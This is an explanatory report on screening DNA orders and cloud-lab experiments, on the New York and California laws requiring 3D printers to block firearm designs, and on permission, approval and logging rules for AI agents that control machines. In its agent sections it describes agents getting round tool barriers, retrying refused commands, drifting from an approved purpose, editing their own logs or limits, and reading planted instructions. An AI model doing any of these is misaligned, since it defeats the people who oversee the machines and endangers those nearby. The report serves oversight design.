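The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would extend mandatory screening beyond federal grantees. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as identity checks, audits, and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a fuller system. A House bill, H.R. 10197, addresses similar issues.

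Support is unusually broad, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 alongside leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the two merged into a law that covers every DNA supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, though its list doesn't mention laboratories that run experiments for other people.

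Another pending bill deals with cloud labs directly, but its purpose is to build more of them. According to NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), the bill would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of cloud labs to generate biological data, partly for training AI models. A publicly funded network would be a good place to test protocol screening, because the Foundation could make screening a condition of taking part and publish how well it worked.

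### Export controls and rules elsewhere

Export controls already apply to cloud labs and their customers in many countries, but only when something crosses a border. The Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants that includes every EU country, agrees on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment to control. Its members enforce these lists through their own laws, such as the EU's dual-use regulation.

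Brockmann and colleagues examine how export controls might apply at each stage of an order from a researcher in Germany to a cloud lab in the United States. The researcher would need an export licence to send the lab a sample that is on an export control list, and the lab might need one to send a product back. The instructions for the experiment could count as controlled technology, although this is unlikely. Interim data, changes to the experiment and the final report could also count. However, much of what a cloud lab produces is early-stage research, which may be exempt as basic science.

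Export licensing rules can also cover unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities have said, that they may be meant for a weapons programme. This catch-all is useful for unfamiliar materials, but it works only if somebody is aware of the danger. A lab is less likely to notice the danger if its software accepts, runs and reports on a job before any employee reads it. The rules normally don't apply when the customer and the lab are in the same country, because nothing is exported.

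According to a survey on British screening policy by DSIT and RAND Europe, users of synthetic DNA in Britain must comply with the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which lists regulated pathogens and toxins. In 2024, the government issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders. The European Commission has included DNA screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which will not be binding unless the EU adopts it.

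| Measure | Whom it covers | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US screening policy, NSTM-6 | Federally funded life scientists and suppliers that sell to them | Binding as a funding condition, with full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers more widely | Pending |
| Cloud LAB Act | A new national network of cloud labs | Pending |
| EU dual-use regulation | Exporters of listed or suspicious items | Binding |
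| UK Act of 2001 | Users of listed pathogens, toxins and related DNA | Binding |
| UK screening guidance | DNA suppliers and their customers | Issued as voluntary |
| EU biotechnology proposal | DNA suppliers | Proposed |

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign nucleic acid suppliers could adopt US screening standards to keep selling to American customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, are still not explicitly required to screen.

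### When an AI agent places the order

An AI agent has no passport or employer, so a cloud lab has to check the identity of the person or institution that owns the account. This works if one scientist uses one agent, but it works poorly if a software company gives its agent a single account and thousands of people submit experiments through it. The lab can then identify the company but not the people submitting the experiments, as with Bambu Lab's Fleet Hub.

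For orders from resellers, the old DNA framework sensibly called for identifying the end user and checking that person too. A cloud lab could do the same when a company places orders for others. It could also require each order to name a person who is responsible for its purpose and whom the lab can telephone. It would be useful for customers to declare that an agent prepared an order, but a lab shouldn't depend on that declaration. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that software barriers built into biological design tools were ineffective against current AI agents.

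Agents also make a customer's written statement of purpose less informative. A vague or muddled explanation used to be a warning sign, but any agent can now write a clear one. Better evidence comes from outside the order, such as a grant, an approval from a university's biosafety committee, or a history of related work. Lab staff have to confirm this evidence with the institution, since an agent can also write a convincing approval letter.

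The person named on the order may not know everything the agent has asked for. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates, and no scientist could have read them all closely. If an agent drifts from the approved purpose, an honest customer may submit a dangerous order. A lab can reduce this risk by approving a project with specified materials and measurements, and stopping any job outside it until the named person confirms the change.

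### Noticing orders split among providers

When someone splits an order among several companies, each supplier sees only its own part. Esvelt raised this as a weakness of the new US policy. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were asked to look for short sequences that a customer could combine, whether they came in one bulk order or several over time. A supplier can check its own records for such sequences, but detecting orders split across companies requires suppliers to share information.

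Companies are reluctant to share order data because customers' designs are often trade secrets. S. 3741 would therefore require suppliers to support split-order detection that preserves privacy. In one possible arrangement, each supplier would send coded fingerprints of its orders to a shared service, which would look for split orders without seeing the designs and alert the suppliers if it found one. The service would still need a reliable way to tell that two accounts belong to the same customer. NSTM-6 takes a smaller step by having screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The authorities can compare reports from different suppliers, but they don't receive orders that no screener flagged.

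Experiments would be harder to match across providers than DNA orders. A DNA sequence looks the same at every supplier, whereas Emerald and Ginkgo describe experiments in different software languages. Two cloud labs would need a common way to record what a protocol does before they could notice that each was running half of the same project. Sharing the names of refused customers would be simpler, and it would catch someone who goes from one provider to the next after a rejection.

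### Giving trusted customers more access

Checking every customer as closely as the riskiest one would make cloud labs slow and expensive, so some researchers propose tiered access. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) develops a version for AI tools that design proteins, based on the rules that banks follow to detect money laundering. The provider requires stronger evidence that users can be trusted for tools that could do more harm. A research institution vouches for each user, software screens what the user generates, and the provider watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared purpose.

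In one example, two users submit designs that resemble viral proteins. One has said the work is for a flu vaccine, so a reviewer lets it continue. The other has said the work concerns the DNA inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, so the same design leads to a closer investigation. Software flags both users, but a person decides whether to suspend access.

A cloud lab could apply the same idea to experiments. Anybody with a verified identity might run catalogue protocols on materials that the lab supplies. Customers who want to send samples or choose their own DNA sequences would need an institution to vouch for them, and custom protocols would need a scientist's review as well. Ginkgo opened with certified protocols, which resembles the lowest of these tiers. The hard part would be deciding when a series of low-tier jobs adds up to a project that belongs in a higher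 tier, as in the example of the three jobs.

Relying on institutions to vouch for customers favours people at established universities and companies over independent researchers, some of whom have good reasons to want a remote lab. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor outsiders and take responsibility for them, but an institution that risks losing its own access has little reason to sponsor a stranger. Vouching also doesn't protect against a malicious employee until the screening or monitoring detects suspicious activity.

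Feldman and colleagues say that providers could adopt their system immediately, without new laws. Individual companies could do so, but a provider that refuses suspicious customers loses business to one that doesn't screen them. Shared exclusion lists would help only among the companies that join. The proposal is modeled on banks, which check their customers largely because the law requires it. There are still few enough cloud labs that a government could impose a similar duty without much disruption, but this will get harder as more open.

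## New York's and California's laws on printed firearms

In 2026 New York and California passed the first US laws meant to make 3D printers block firearm parts. Both depend on firearm blueprint detection, software that compares a design sent to a printer with known firearm parts and stops close matches from printing. This resembles screening DNA orders, except that the check would apply to the customer's own machine. Neither state requires the software yet. New York's requirement will probably start in about 2029, if it starts at all, and California's depends on an industry standard that nobody has published.

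### The controls that came first

Licensed US gun manufacturers have to put a serial number on every gun, which lets police trace it. "Ghost guns" have no serial numbers. People assemble them from kits or make the parts at home, usually without a background check. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, required sellers of gun-building kits to add serial numbers and follow the same rules as sellers of finished guns. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* explains that the Court accepted that the word "weapon" could cover unfinished objects with a clear purpose. The rule covers sales of kits, so it has little effect on a person who prints parts from a downloaded file.

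Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to figures from the advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026).

California also regulates the machines. By the time it passed the act in LegiScan's *CA AB1089* (2023), only a state-licensed manufacturer could legally use a 3D printer to make a firearm there. The state also restricts the sale of CNC mills whose sole or main purpose is making guns. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a related rule on marketing. If a seller markets a mill or printer to people who want to make guns and doesn't check whether the buyer may legally do so, a court will presume that the seller has broken the law unless the seller proves otherwise. The rule doesn't affect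 a company that sells an ordinary mill to an ordinary workshop.

Other controls apply to design files. In California, people can sue anyone who knowingly distributes digital instructions for making guns to a person in the state, with exceptions for recipients such as licensed manufacturers and the police. Courts have had to decide whether such files count as free speech. In 2026 a federal appeals court, ruling on a similar New Jersey law, held that computer code is inherently functional, so anyone challenging such a law has to show that the code also expresses something. A federal court in Florida followed this reasoning in a case about California's rules.

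Some websites that host 3D models also ban and remove gun designs, but the designs are still widely available elsewhere. None of these controls prevents someone who already has a file from printing it.

### What the recovery figures count

According to a US Department of Justice report, police notified federal authorities of nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier. Some of the rise may come from police reporting such guns more often. Lieb notes that the report did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers, so the figures show that homemade guns have become common in criminal cases, but not how many of them a check in a printer could have prevented.

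Everytown does count printed guns separately. According to the bill's author, it found that recoveries of these guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The committee's analysis repeats the percentage without giving the number of guns, so the rise could have been from 10 guns to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000.

The category is also imprecise. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* points out that desktop printers can make some parts of a gun but not a complete one. One police department might record a gun with printed and purchased parts as printed, while another might record it as a kit.

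### What New York's law requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It is part of a budget act passed by the New York State Legislature (2026) and changes both criminal law and the rules for selling machines.

The criminal part makes it a class D felony to manufacture, or cause someone else to manufacture, a ghost gun or a major component of a firearm. It is a misdemeanor to knowingly provide digital firearm manufacturing code to anyone who doesn't hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. (Farrar calls this a felony, but the enacted text makes it a class A misdemeanor.) A sender who reasonably believes that the recipient won't use the code illegally does not commit this offence. Possessing the code is a misdemeanor only if the person intends to make an illegal weapon or to pass the code to someone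 who isn't allowed to have it. These provisions took effect in late August 2026.

The sales rule will prohibit selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless the printer has blocking technology. The act's definition of "three-dimensional printer" includes machines that shape an object by cutting material away (subtractive manufacturing), so it covers CNC mills and lathes. The act has no exemption for industrial machines.

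Before each job, a detector must evaluate the file and determine that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The illegal parts include major components, parts for converting a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun, and unfinished frames or receivers, which form the main body of a gun. The printer must not print an unchecked file. The Duke filter similarly blocks a call that it can't review.

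Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* sets out the steps that come before the sales ban:

- State agencies convene a working group within 90 days, which meant by late August 2026. Its members must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence and firearms regulation.
- The group recommends minimum standards within a year of convening.
- The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services issues rules within nine months of receiving the recommendations.

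The sales ban begins one year after the state makes the rules, which would be about May 2029 if every step took its full time. But if the working group reports that blocking technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to make any rules until the group changes its mind. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York in *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that the law could be "a complete game changer". The station reported that the law would take effect the following week, which could easily have misled printer owners because the sales ban was about three years away.

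The division may also build a library of firearm designs, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. A leak could be harmful, so the division must restrict access and prohibit users from passing on the files.

New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) allows only one exemption from the sales ban. A buyer who holds both firearms licences can ask the attorney general for permission to buy a machine without blocking technology. Film studios, universities and factories are not exempt.

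The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and order repayment, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product also exists, but it applies to "gun industry members" and to products such as firearms, ammunition and gun-making code. The definitions don't mention printers or the companies that make them, so an ordinary printer manufacturer would probably not have to pay it.

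### Why California is waiting for a standard

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026), dated 26 September, includes AB 2047 among its ten bills. Earlier versions of AB 2047 were much stricter. The June draft would have required the state's Department of Justice to write its own detection standards by September 2028 and banned the sale of printers that lacked blocking technology from December 2029. It would also have required manufacturers to certify each model, made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, and let the state seek up to $25,000 per violation.

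CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarizes how the legislature removed these provisions. In August, the legislature made the whole mandate depend on ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards for many industries. The Assembly approved the final version by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, the department must check every three months, starting by 1 July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology that demonstrates the technology is feasible. If it finds one, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations, and the sales ban begins a year later. If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and used all its time, the ban would begin in mid-2030. A standard found just before the cutoff in July 2029 could delay the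 ban until mid-2032.

If ASTM hasn't published a standard by the cutoff, the department no longer has to look for one. The law would stay on the books but would probably never take effect.

This arrangement answers the objection that California was ordering companies to install technology that might not work. In Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), Kerry Stevenson speculates that legislators chose it so that they could vote for a popular gun-safety bill and leave ASTM to take the blame if it achieved nothing.

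ASTM has no duty to write the standard, and California can't order it to. Manufacturers take part in ASTM's committees, so companies that oppose the mandate could influence whether it ever begins. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized an earlier draft of the bill for letting private organizations define the rules. The final text gives the state some protection against a weak standard, because the department may add its own requirements or adopt another state's standards, such as New York's. However, New York's standards alone would not start California's process.

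AB 2047 covers only 3D printers. It doesn't mention CNC mills, which California's existing laws name separately from printers. It exempts printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry. The June draft also exempted printers made for industrial companies and licensed gun manufacturers, but the final law leaves any further exemptions to the department. Unless the department exempts them, licensed gun manufacturers in California would have to buy printers that block the printing of guns.

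The final law makes it illegal to sell a printer without the required technology but sets no penalty. Prosecutors might instead use the state's general unfair competition law, which covers illegal business practices.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and CNC machines | 3D printers |
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers one | Manufacturers and other sellers |
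| Start of sales ban, if each step takes its full time | About May 2029 | Mid-2030 to mid-2032 |
| What could prevent it | A finding that blocking isn't feasible | No suitable ASTM standard by July 2029 |
| Exemptions | Buyers with state and federal licences | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| Enforcement | Court orders, repayment and private lawsuits | None specified |

As of December 2026, stores in both states can still sell 3D printers without blocking technology. New York's working group should have started, but it is unclear whether it has met. ASTM had not written the standard as of October, according to *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026).

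### How software compares shapes

A design file often describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. Detection software can use the mesh to measure features such as the object's proportions and the positions of its holes, then compare them with the same measurements for every part in a library. The software blocks the job if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a plant from a photograph.

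Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-search software, told the Associated Press that the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Companies already use such software to find parts, but errors matter less there because an engineer looking for a bracket can ignore a bad search result, whereas a bad result on a printer blocks the print job.

New York's detector must also be able to read "geometric code", which apparently means G-code. This is harder because G-code lists movements instead of surfaces, so the software has to reconstruct the object from the nozzle's path. On a CNC mill, the program describes what to remove, so the finished shape also depends on the block of stock. The file may not describe that block, as with the clamp in the earlier example.

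Many gun parts have simple shapes, so ordinary objects can resemble them. Rory Mir of EFF cites a pipe and an S-shaped wall hook, which could look like a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A prop or replica may look even more like the real thing.

The two laws also make detection harder by defining some parts by their purpose. New York's definition covers any part "designed and intended" for converting a semi-automatic weapon. A file can show a part's dimensions but usually not the designer's intent. Stevenson makes the same objection, asking how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube. Some parts may be distinctive enough to have no plausible innocent use, and a detector limited to those would be more reliable than one that tried to cover every component.

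### How rare firearm parts lead to false alarms

Neither law sets an acceptable error rate, and neither Chultarsky nor the critics Lieb quoted gave a measured rate. California's June draft would have required limits on missed parts and false alarms, but the legislature removed that requirement along with the other technical ones.

An invented example shows why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose that people send a million jobs to their printers and ten of those jobs are firearm parts. A detector catches 95% of firearm parts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

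```
true alarms:   10 × 0.95      = 9.5
false alarms:  999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
```

The detector would find nine or ten firearm parts and block about 10,000 harmless jobs. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct, even though the detector's error rates seem low.

Even catching every firearm part would barely change this, because it would add only half a true alarm on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 100,000. A higher similarity threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more firearm parts.

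The real proportion of prints that are firearm parts is unknown and surely varies between users. It would be much higher on printers that police already suspect are being used to make guns, and an alarm there would be more likely to be correct, but the laws would apply the detector to everybody.

False alarms would also affect some owners more than others. Most might never see one, while a small business that prints wall hooks could have the same product refused every time. Neither state's law requires a person to review a match, as suppliers do with DNA orders, or gives an owner a way to appeal. New York's working group could recommend an appeal process, which would help honest owners at least as much as a small improvement in the software.

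### The arguments for and against blocking

Supporters say that earlier laws punish people after they have made a gun, while blocking technology could prevent them from making it. Everytown, which sponsored AB 2047, points to teenagers too young to buy a handgun legally. Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D Printed Guns* mentions an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom when police found him. In another case, a man on probation for domestic violence had already made guns and had a printer running in his closet when investigators arrived.

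A detector can be useful even if it stops only some people. Farrar describes supporters as betting that some people will give up if the easy route stops working. This is plausible for an impulsive teenager with a new printer, but much less so for an organized seller.

Critics reply that determined people will find other ways to make guns. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that the technology is "not going to work", although his association supports both states' efforts. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* calls the task essentially impossible because weapon parts can take so many shapes. That is a good reason not to expect complete protection. The stronger practical objection is that nobody has shown how many illegal guns a detector would prevent, so legislators can't weigh that benefit against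 the number of harmless print jobs it would block.

Civil-liberties groups object to having software inspect every print. Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, describes the New York law as a mandate for "surveillance and censorship". Sending files to an outside service for checking could expose unreleased products and private artwork, but neither law requires this. A printer could instead compare files with a stored set of measurements, if it had enough memory and received updates. State standards could require such local checks, which would remove most of the privacy problem and let people keep printing when the internet connection fails.

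Another worry is that governments or companies will use the same software to block other things. Farrar gives protest symbols and replacement parts as examples. Both laws cover only firearms and related parts, so requiring printers to block anything else would take new legislation. A manufacturer could still choose to block other files without a new law. To address this, the rules could require companies to tell owners which categories their printers block.

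The answer to the free-speech question is harder to predict. The Judiciary Committee thought that blocking software was arguably functional, which would give it less protection as speech. It also acknowledged that courts have disagreed about how to treat code and that limiting a machine with many lawful uses was a new step for California.

Gun-rights groups object that the laws mainly restrict law-abiding people. The National Rifle Association calls homemade guns an American tradition, and the California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that the mandate violates the Second Amendment. The committee answered that AB 2047 regulates the sale of machines rather than the possession of guns, and that the Supreme Court has accepted conditions on commercial gun sales. It added that printing a firearm without a manufacturing licence is already illegal in California. The committee was analyzing the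 June draft, and a court may disagree.

In August the NRA and other groups sued over New York's law, but they challenged a separate provision on pistols that people can easily convert into machine guns, according to *Gun groups sue over NY law* (Vielkind, 2026). A ruling on that provision may have little bearing on printers.

The main objections for manufacturers and their customers are cost and restrictions on ordinary use. The California Rifle & Pistol Association predicted higher prices and harm to small businesses. EFF warned that an earlier draft would have locked owners into the manufacturer's software, a complaint that Bambu Lab's customers had already made about its authorization system. The final California text no longer prescribes a particular design, and both states must decide that the technology is feasible before they require it. Neither law limits the cost, however, so technology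 judged feasible could still be expensive.

The rules could also affect printers sold outside the two states. Farrar expects manufacturers to add the technology to printers for every market because New York and California have so many customers. A group of prosecutors has already asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to do this throughout the United States. If a detector makes many mistakes, they may also affect people in states that don't require it.

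### When an AI agent sends the job

A detector in the printer has a clear advantage when an AI agent controls the machine because it applies to every sender, like the macros in Trailor's printer. It also doesn't depend on the model to refuse the job or to recognize from a list of coordinates what a part is for.

To provide this protection, the detector has to check jobs at the printer. If it runs only in the manufacturer's design software, it won't see files that an agent sends directly to the printer. New York's definition seems to require checks at the printer, because the printer itself must not start an unchecked job.

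The protection will take years to reach most machines. There are more than three million 3D printers in the world, according to Lieb, and the laws don't require anyone to modify a printer they already own. An agent can keep using an old printer for as long as it works. Owners may find it harder to sell one, because although California's June draft exempted private sales of printers bought before the rules began, neither final law does. CNC mills often last for decades, so New York's rule would affect workshops even more slowly.

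If a printer mistakenly blocked a wall hook as a firearm part, the owner of a wall-hook business would recognize the mistake and contact the manufacturer. An agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try to fix it. Its instructions should require it to stop and ask the owner, and the printer should enforce this by holding the job until a person responds. Otherwise, a harmless order could produce a record that looks like a deliberate attempt to print a banned part.

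The criminal laws fit agents less well than the detector does. A court can't convict an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to look at the people around it. If an owner tells an agent to make an illegal gun part, the agent is a tool and the owner is responsible. But suppose a small print shop lets an agent accept orders and start jobs overnight. A customer knowingly orders an illegal part under the name "bracket," and the agent prints it without the owner knowing what it is.

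New York's offence of distributing gun-making code requires a person to act "knowingly", and its possession offence requires an unlawful intention. The sleeping owner would probably meet neither requirement. The manufacturing offence doesn't specify a mental state, but New York courts generally require some form of guilty mind unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. Convicting an owner who had taken reasonable care would be harsh, but an owner who had ignored several warnings from the printer could not easily claim to be surprised.

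Unattended operation can also weaken an owner's defence. New York protects a sender of gun-making code who reasonably believes that the recipient won't misuse it. If an agent automatically forwards files to other businesses, the owner may have no belief about any particular recipient. The owner might not have acted knowingly, but if a prosecutor showed that the owner knew what the agent was sending, this defence would be difficult to use.

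California makes it illegal to knowingly, willfully or recklessly cause "another person" to manufacture firearms unlawfully. An AI agent is not a person, so the wording doesn't cover someone who directs an agent to do this. Prosecutors would probably treat that human as the manufacturer instead. The word "recklessly" is more useful for unattended machines, because it can cover someone who ignores a serious risk they know about, even if they don't know about the particular job.

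Neither state's new law assigns duties to the developer of an AI agent or to a person who leaves one in charge of a printer. California already requires companies in the gun industry to use reasonable controls to prevent misuse of their products. A similar duty could apply to businesses that let agents accept manufacturing orders from the public. The owner would then have to show what precautions the business took, such as checking customers and reviewing blocked jobs, and a court would not have to decide what anyone knew about a part that no person had seen.

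## How permission to act on machines should be granted, checked and logged

A print shop that lets an agent run jobs overnight needs rules for what the agent may do alone and a record of what it did. Each earlier case includes a partial safeguard, such as Trailor's allowlist, Duke's tokens or Bambu Lab's plate check. An owner can combine these safeguards by sorting actions according to how much harm they could do.

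### Five classes of action

The table combines safeguards from the earlier cases. It is not an official standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The time limits are only examples.

| Class of action | Who may permit it | Check before execution | When permission expires | How the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading state, such as temperature or position | The owner, once | The agent's identity and the rate of its requests | After 90 days, or when the owner disconnects the agent | Nothing to stop |
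| Reversible action within limits, such as moving an empty print head | The owner, through a standing rule | Allowlist, numerical limits and live machine state | At the end of the session | Any person or agent can pause it |
| Using up material, such as a print or a reagent | A named user, for each job | The exact file, the material loaded and a clear workspace | After one start, or after an hour unused | Any person or agent can pause or cancel it |
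| Starting unattended heat or motion | The person responsible for the room, for each run | All of the above, plus a working cutoff and a person on call | After one start, with a fixed finishing time | A cutoff that needs neither the agent nor the network |
| Irreversible or hazardous action, such as mixing reactive chemicals | A trained person at the machine, for each action | The live state and a written review of the hazards | After one use, or after five minutes | An emergency stop within reach and a safe state chosen in advance |

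The class of a command such as G28 depends on whether a job is running, so the software has to read the machine's state before it picks a row. If a command fits more than one row, the software should apply the strictest. It should refuse a command that nobody has classified.

Commands that only make a machine safer, such as turning off a printer's heater, need no permission. The owner has to list these commands for each machine, because a command that is safe for a printer may not be safe for a chemical reactor. The safe action when a run reaches its finishing time also depends on the machine. A printer can switch off its heaters, but a reactor may have to keep stirring and cooling for hours after the agent's permission has ended.

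Even reading carries some risk, since a camera can show people or confidential parts, and an error message can contain planted instructions.

No entry in the table should allow the agent to change its own limits, move a command to a lower class, edit the log or switch off an interlock. People should make those changes from an account that the agent can't use. The table doesn't cover what an object is for, so a shop that takes orders from strangers still needs to screen its customers.

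### Why a person cannot approve everything

Suppose an automated workshop generates 500 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to read each request, look at the machine and decide:

```
500 × 2 minutes = 1,000 minutes = 16 hours 40 minutes
```

That is about two full-time jobs. An order in the simulated factory took up to 292 tool calls, and approving all 292 would take almost ten hours.

Most people faced with 500 requests a day would spend less time on each one. At ten seconds each, the requests would take 83 minutes, but ten seconds isn't long enough to check whether someone has moved a clamp. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the approver would see a dangerous one about every two days and could correctly approve all the others without reading them.

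There is little direct evidence about people who approve an agent's machine commands, and the closest evidence concerns alarms. In hospitals, "alarm fatigue" means that staff hear so many false alarms that they respond late or not at all. CISA and its partner agencies warn that false alarms from AI can similarly distract operators in industrial plants and lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults. One account of Ginkgo's overfilled plate suggests that noticing a problem isn't always enough.

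A person has the most control when they approve each action, but this works only when there are few actions. It suits the last row of the table.

A person can instead approve a whole job, such as one file on one printer with one material. If the 500 actions belong to 20 jobs and each job takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. The approver can also see what the steps do together, which is hard to judge from single commands. However, the person approves a plan made before the job begins, so software has to confirm that the agent is still following it, for example with a token tied to the exact content approved, and pause the job if the machine's state no longer fits the plan.

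Approving actions by class takes the least time, because the owner writes a rule once and the software applies it to every action of that kind. If rules cover 480 of 500 actions, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each of the other 20, the review takes 40 minutes. But a mistake in a rule lets through every command of that kind. Permitted actions can also add up to something nobody would have approved, such as many small additions of liquid that overfill a vessel. The software therefore needs to keep running totals as well as check each command.

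Permission rules are hard to write before anyone knows what the agent will need. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access its task requires, when nobody can fully predict its actions. Approving access job by job partly solves this problem. The agent starts with a short list of tools, asks for others when it needs them, and loses the extra access when the job ends.

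### What the log should record

A useful log lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and why the software allowed it. Here is an invented entry for the failed heating test described at the beginning:

```
{"number": 4182,
 "time": "2026-12-04T22:14:07Z",
 "requester": "owner",
 "agent": "print-agent-2",
 "model_version": "example-model-5.1",
 "command": "M104 S200",
 "state_before": {"job": "none", "nozzle_C": 22},
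 "rule": "attended-heating, version 7",
 "approver": "owner",
 "result": "acknowledged",
 "sensors_after_60s": {"nozzle_C": 27}}
```

The result alone suggests success, but the sensor reading shows that the nozzle barely warmed up. The next log entries would include the command that switched the heater off too early.

Each log entry needs separate fields for the requester, the agent and the approver, even when the same person requests and approves the job. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the owner or the agent used the owner's account. If several people share an agent, the requester field has to show which of them asked for the job.

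The model version matters because two versions of a model can behave quite differently. The rule version also matters because an approval can outlast the limits it was based on, as happened at Duke.

The log should include the exact command rather than the agent's description of it. For a print or cutting program, it should also include a copy of the file. The agent's stated reason is also worth saving, labeled as the agent's account rather than as fact. If the reason came from a web page or an email, the log should include that source so investigators can check it for planted instructions.

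Refused commands need entries too. Ten refusals in a minute might mean that an agent is trying variations until one gets through.

### Protecting the log and reading it

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, perhaps accidentally while tidying up files. The log should therefore be append-only, like Duke's, and on a computer that the agent doesn't control. Sensors should send readings directly to the log, because the agent could introduce errors into readings that pass through it.

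Software can make later changes detectable by linking the entries with hashes, which Duke's filter uses to recognize scripts:

```
hash of entry 4182 = H(contents of entry 4182, hash of entry 4181)
```

If someone alters entry 4181, the hash function H gives it a different hash, which no longer matches the value used for entry 4182. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the owner should regularly send the latest hash to another service. A mismatch with the saved hash would reveal the change. This method doesn't protect entries added since the last saved hash, and it can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

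Different people need the log at different times:

- Monitoring software reads each entry as it arrives and alerts a person or stops the machine.
- The owner reads the refusals and unusual sensor readings after every unattended run.
- Someone who didn't set up the system checks a random sample each month.
- An investigator reads everything connected with an accident or a near miss.

Only the monitoring software can limit damage while it is happening. Trailor's log, for example, helped him explain a lost print but not save it. Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the hazard. An alert after a minute may save a long chemical reaction, but it can't stop a cutter about to hit a clamp.

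The monitor can fail too. A simple test is to send a harmless command that should cause an alert and see whether the alert arrives.

### What official guidance covers

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners give more guidance on handling failures than on granting permission. They advise owners to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to manual control or ordinary automation, and to plan how to bypass a failed AI system. They also recommend testing the AI away from the production line, first in simple tests and later with real hardware. Where possible, they advise sending data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network.

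An agent that runs a machine can't follow that last recommendation completely, because it has to send commands back. The guidance describes language models as typically working in business systems, while narrower predictive models work closer to the equipment. Printer agents instead put a language model directly above the machine's controller. The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." A permission scheme should therefore name a person responsible for every unattended machine.

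*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their permissions. These include securing the monitors, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as involving only actions that nobody told the agent to take, so it excludes cases where an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. A workshop should log and investigate both kinds of incident because the machine can do the same damage in each.

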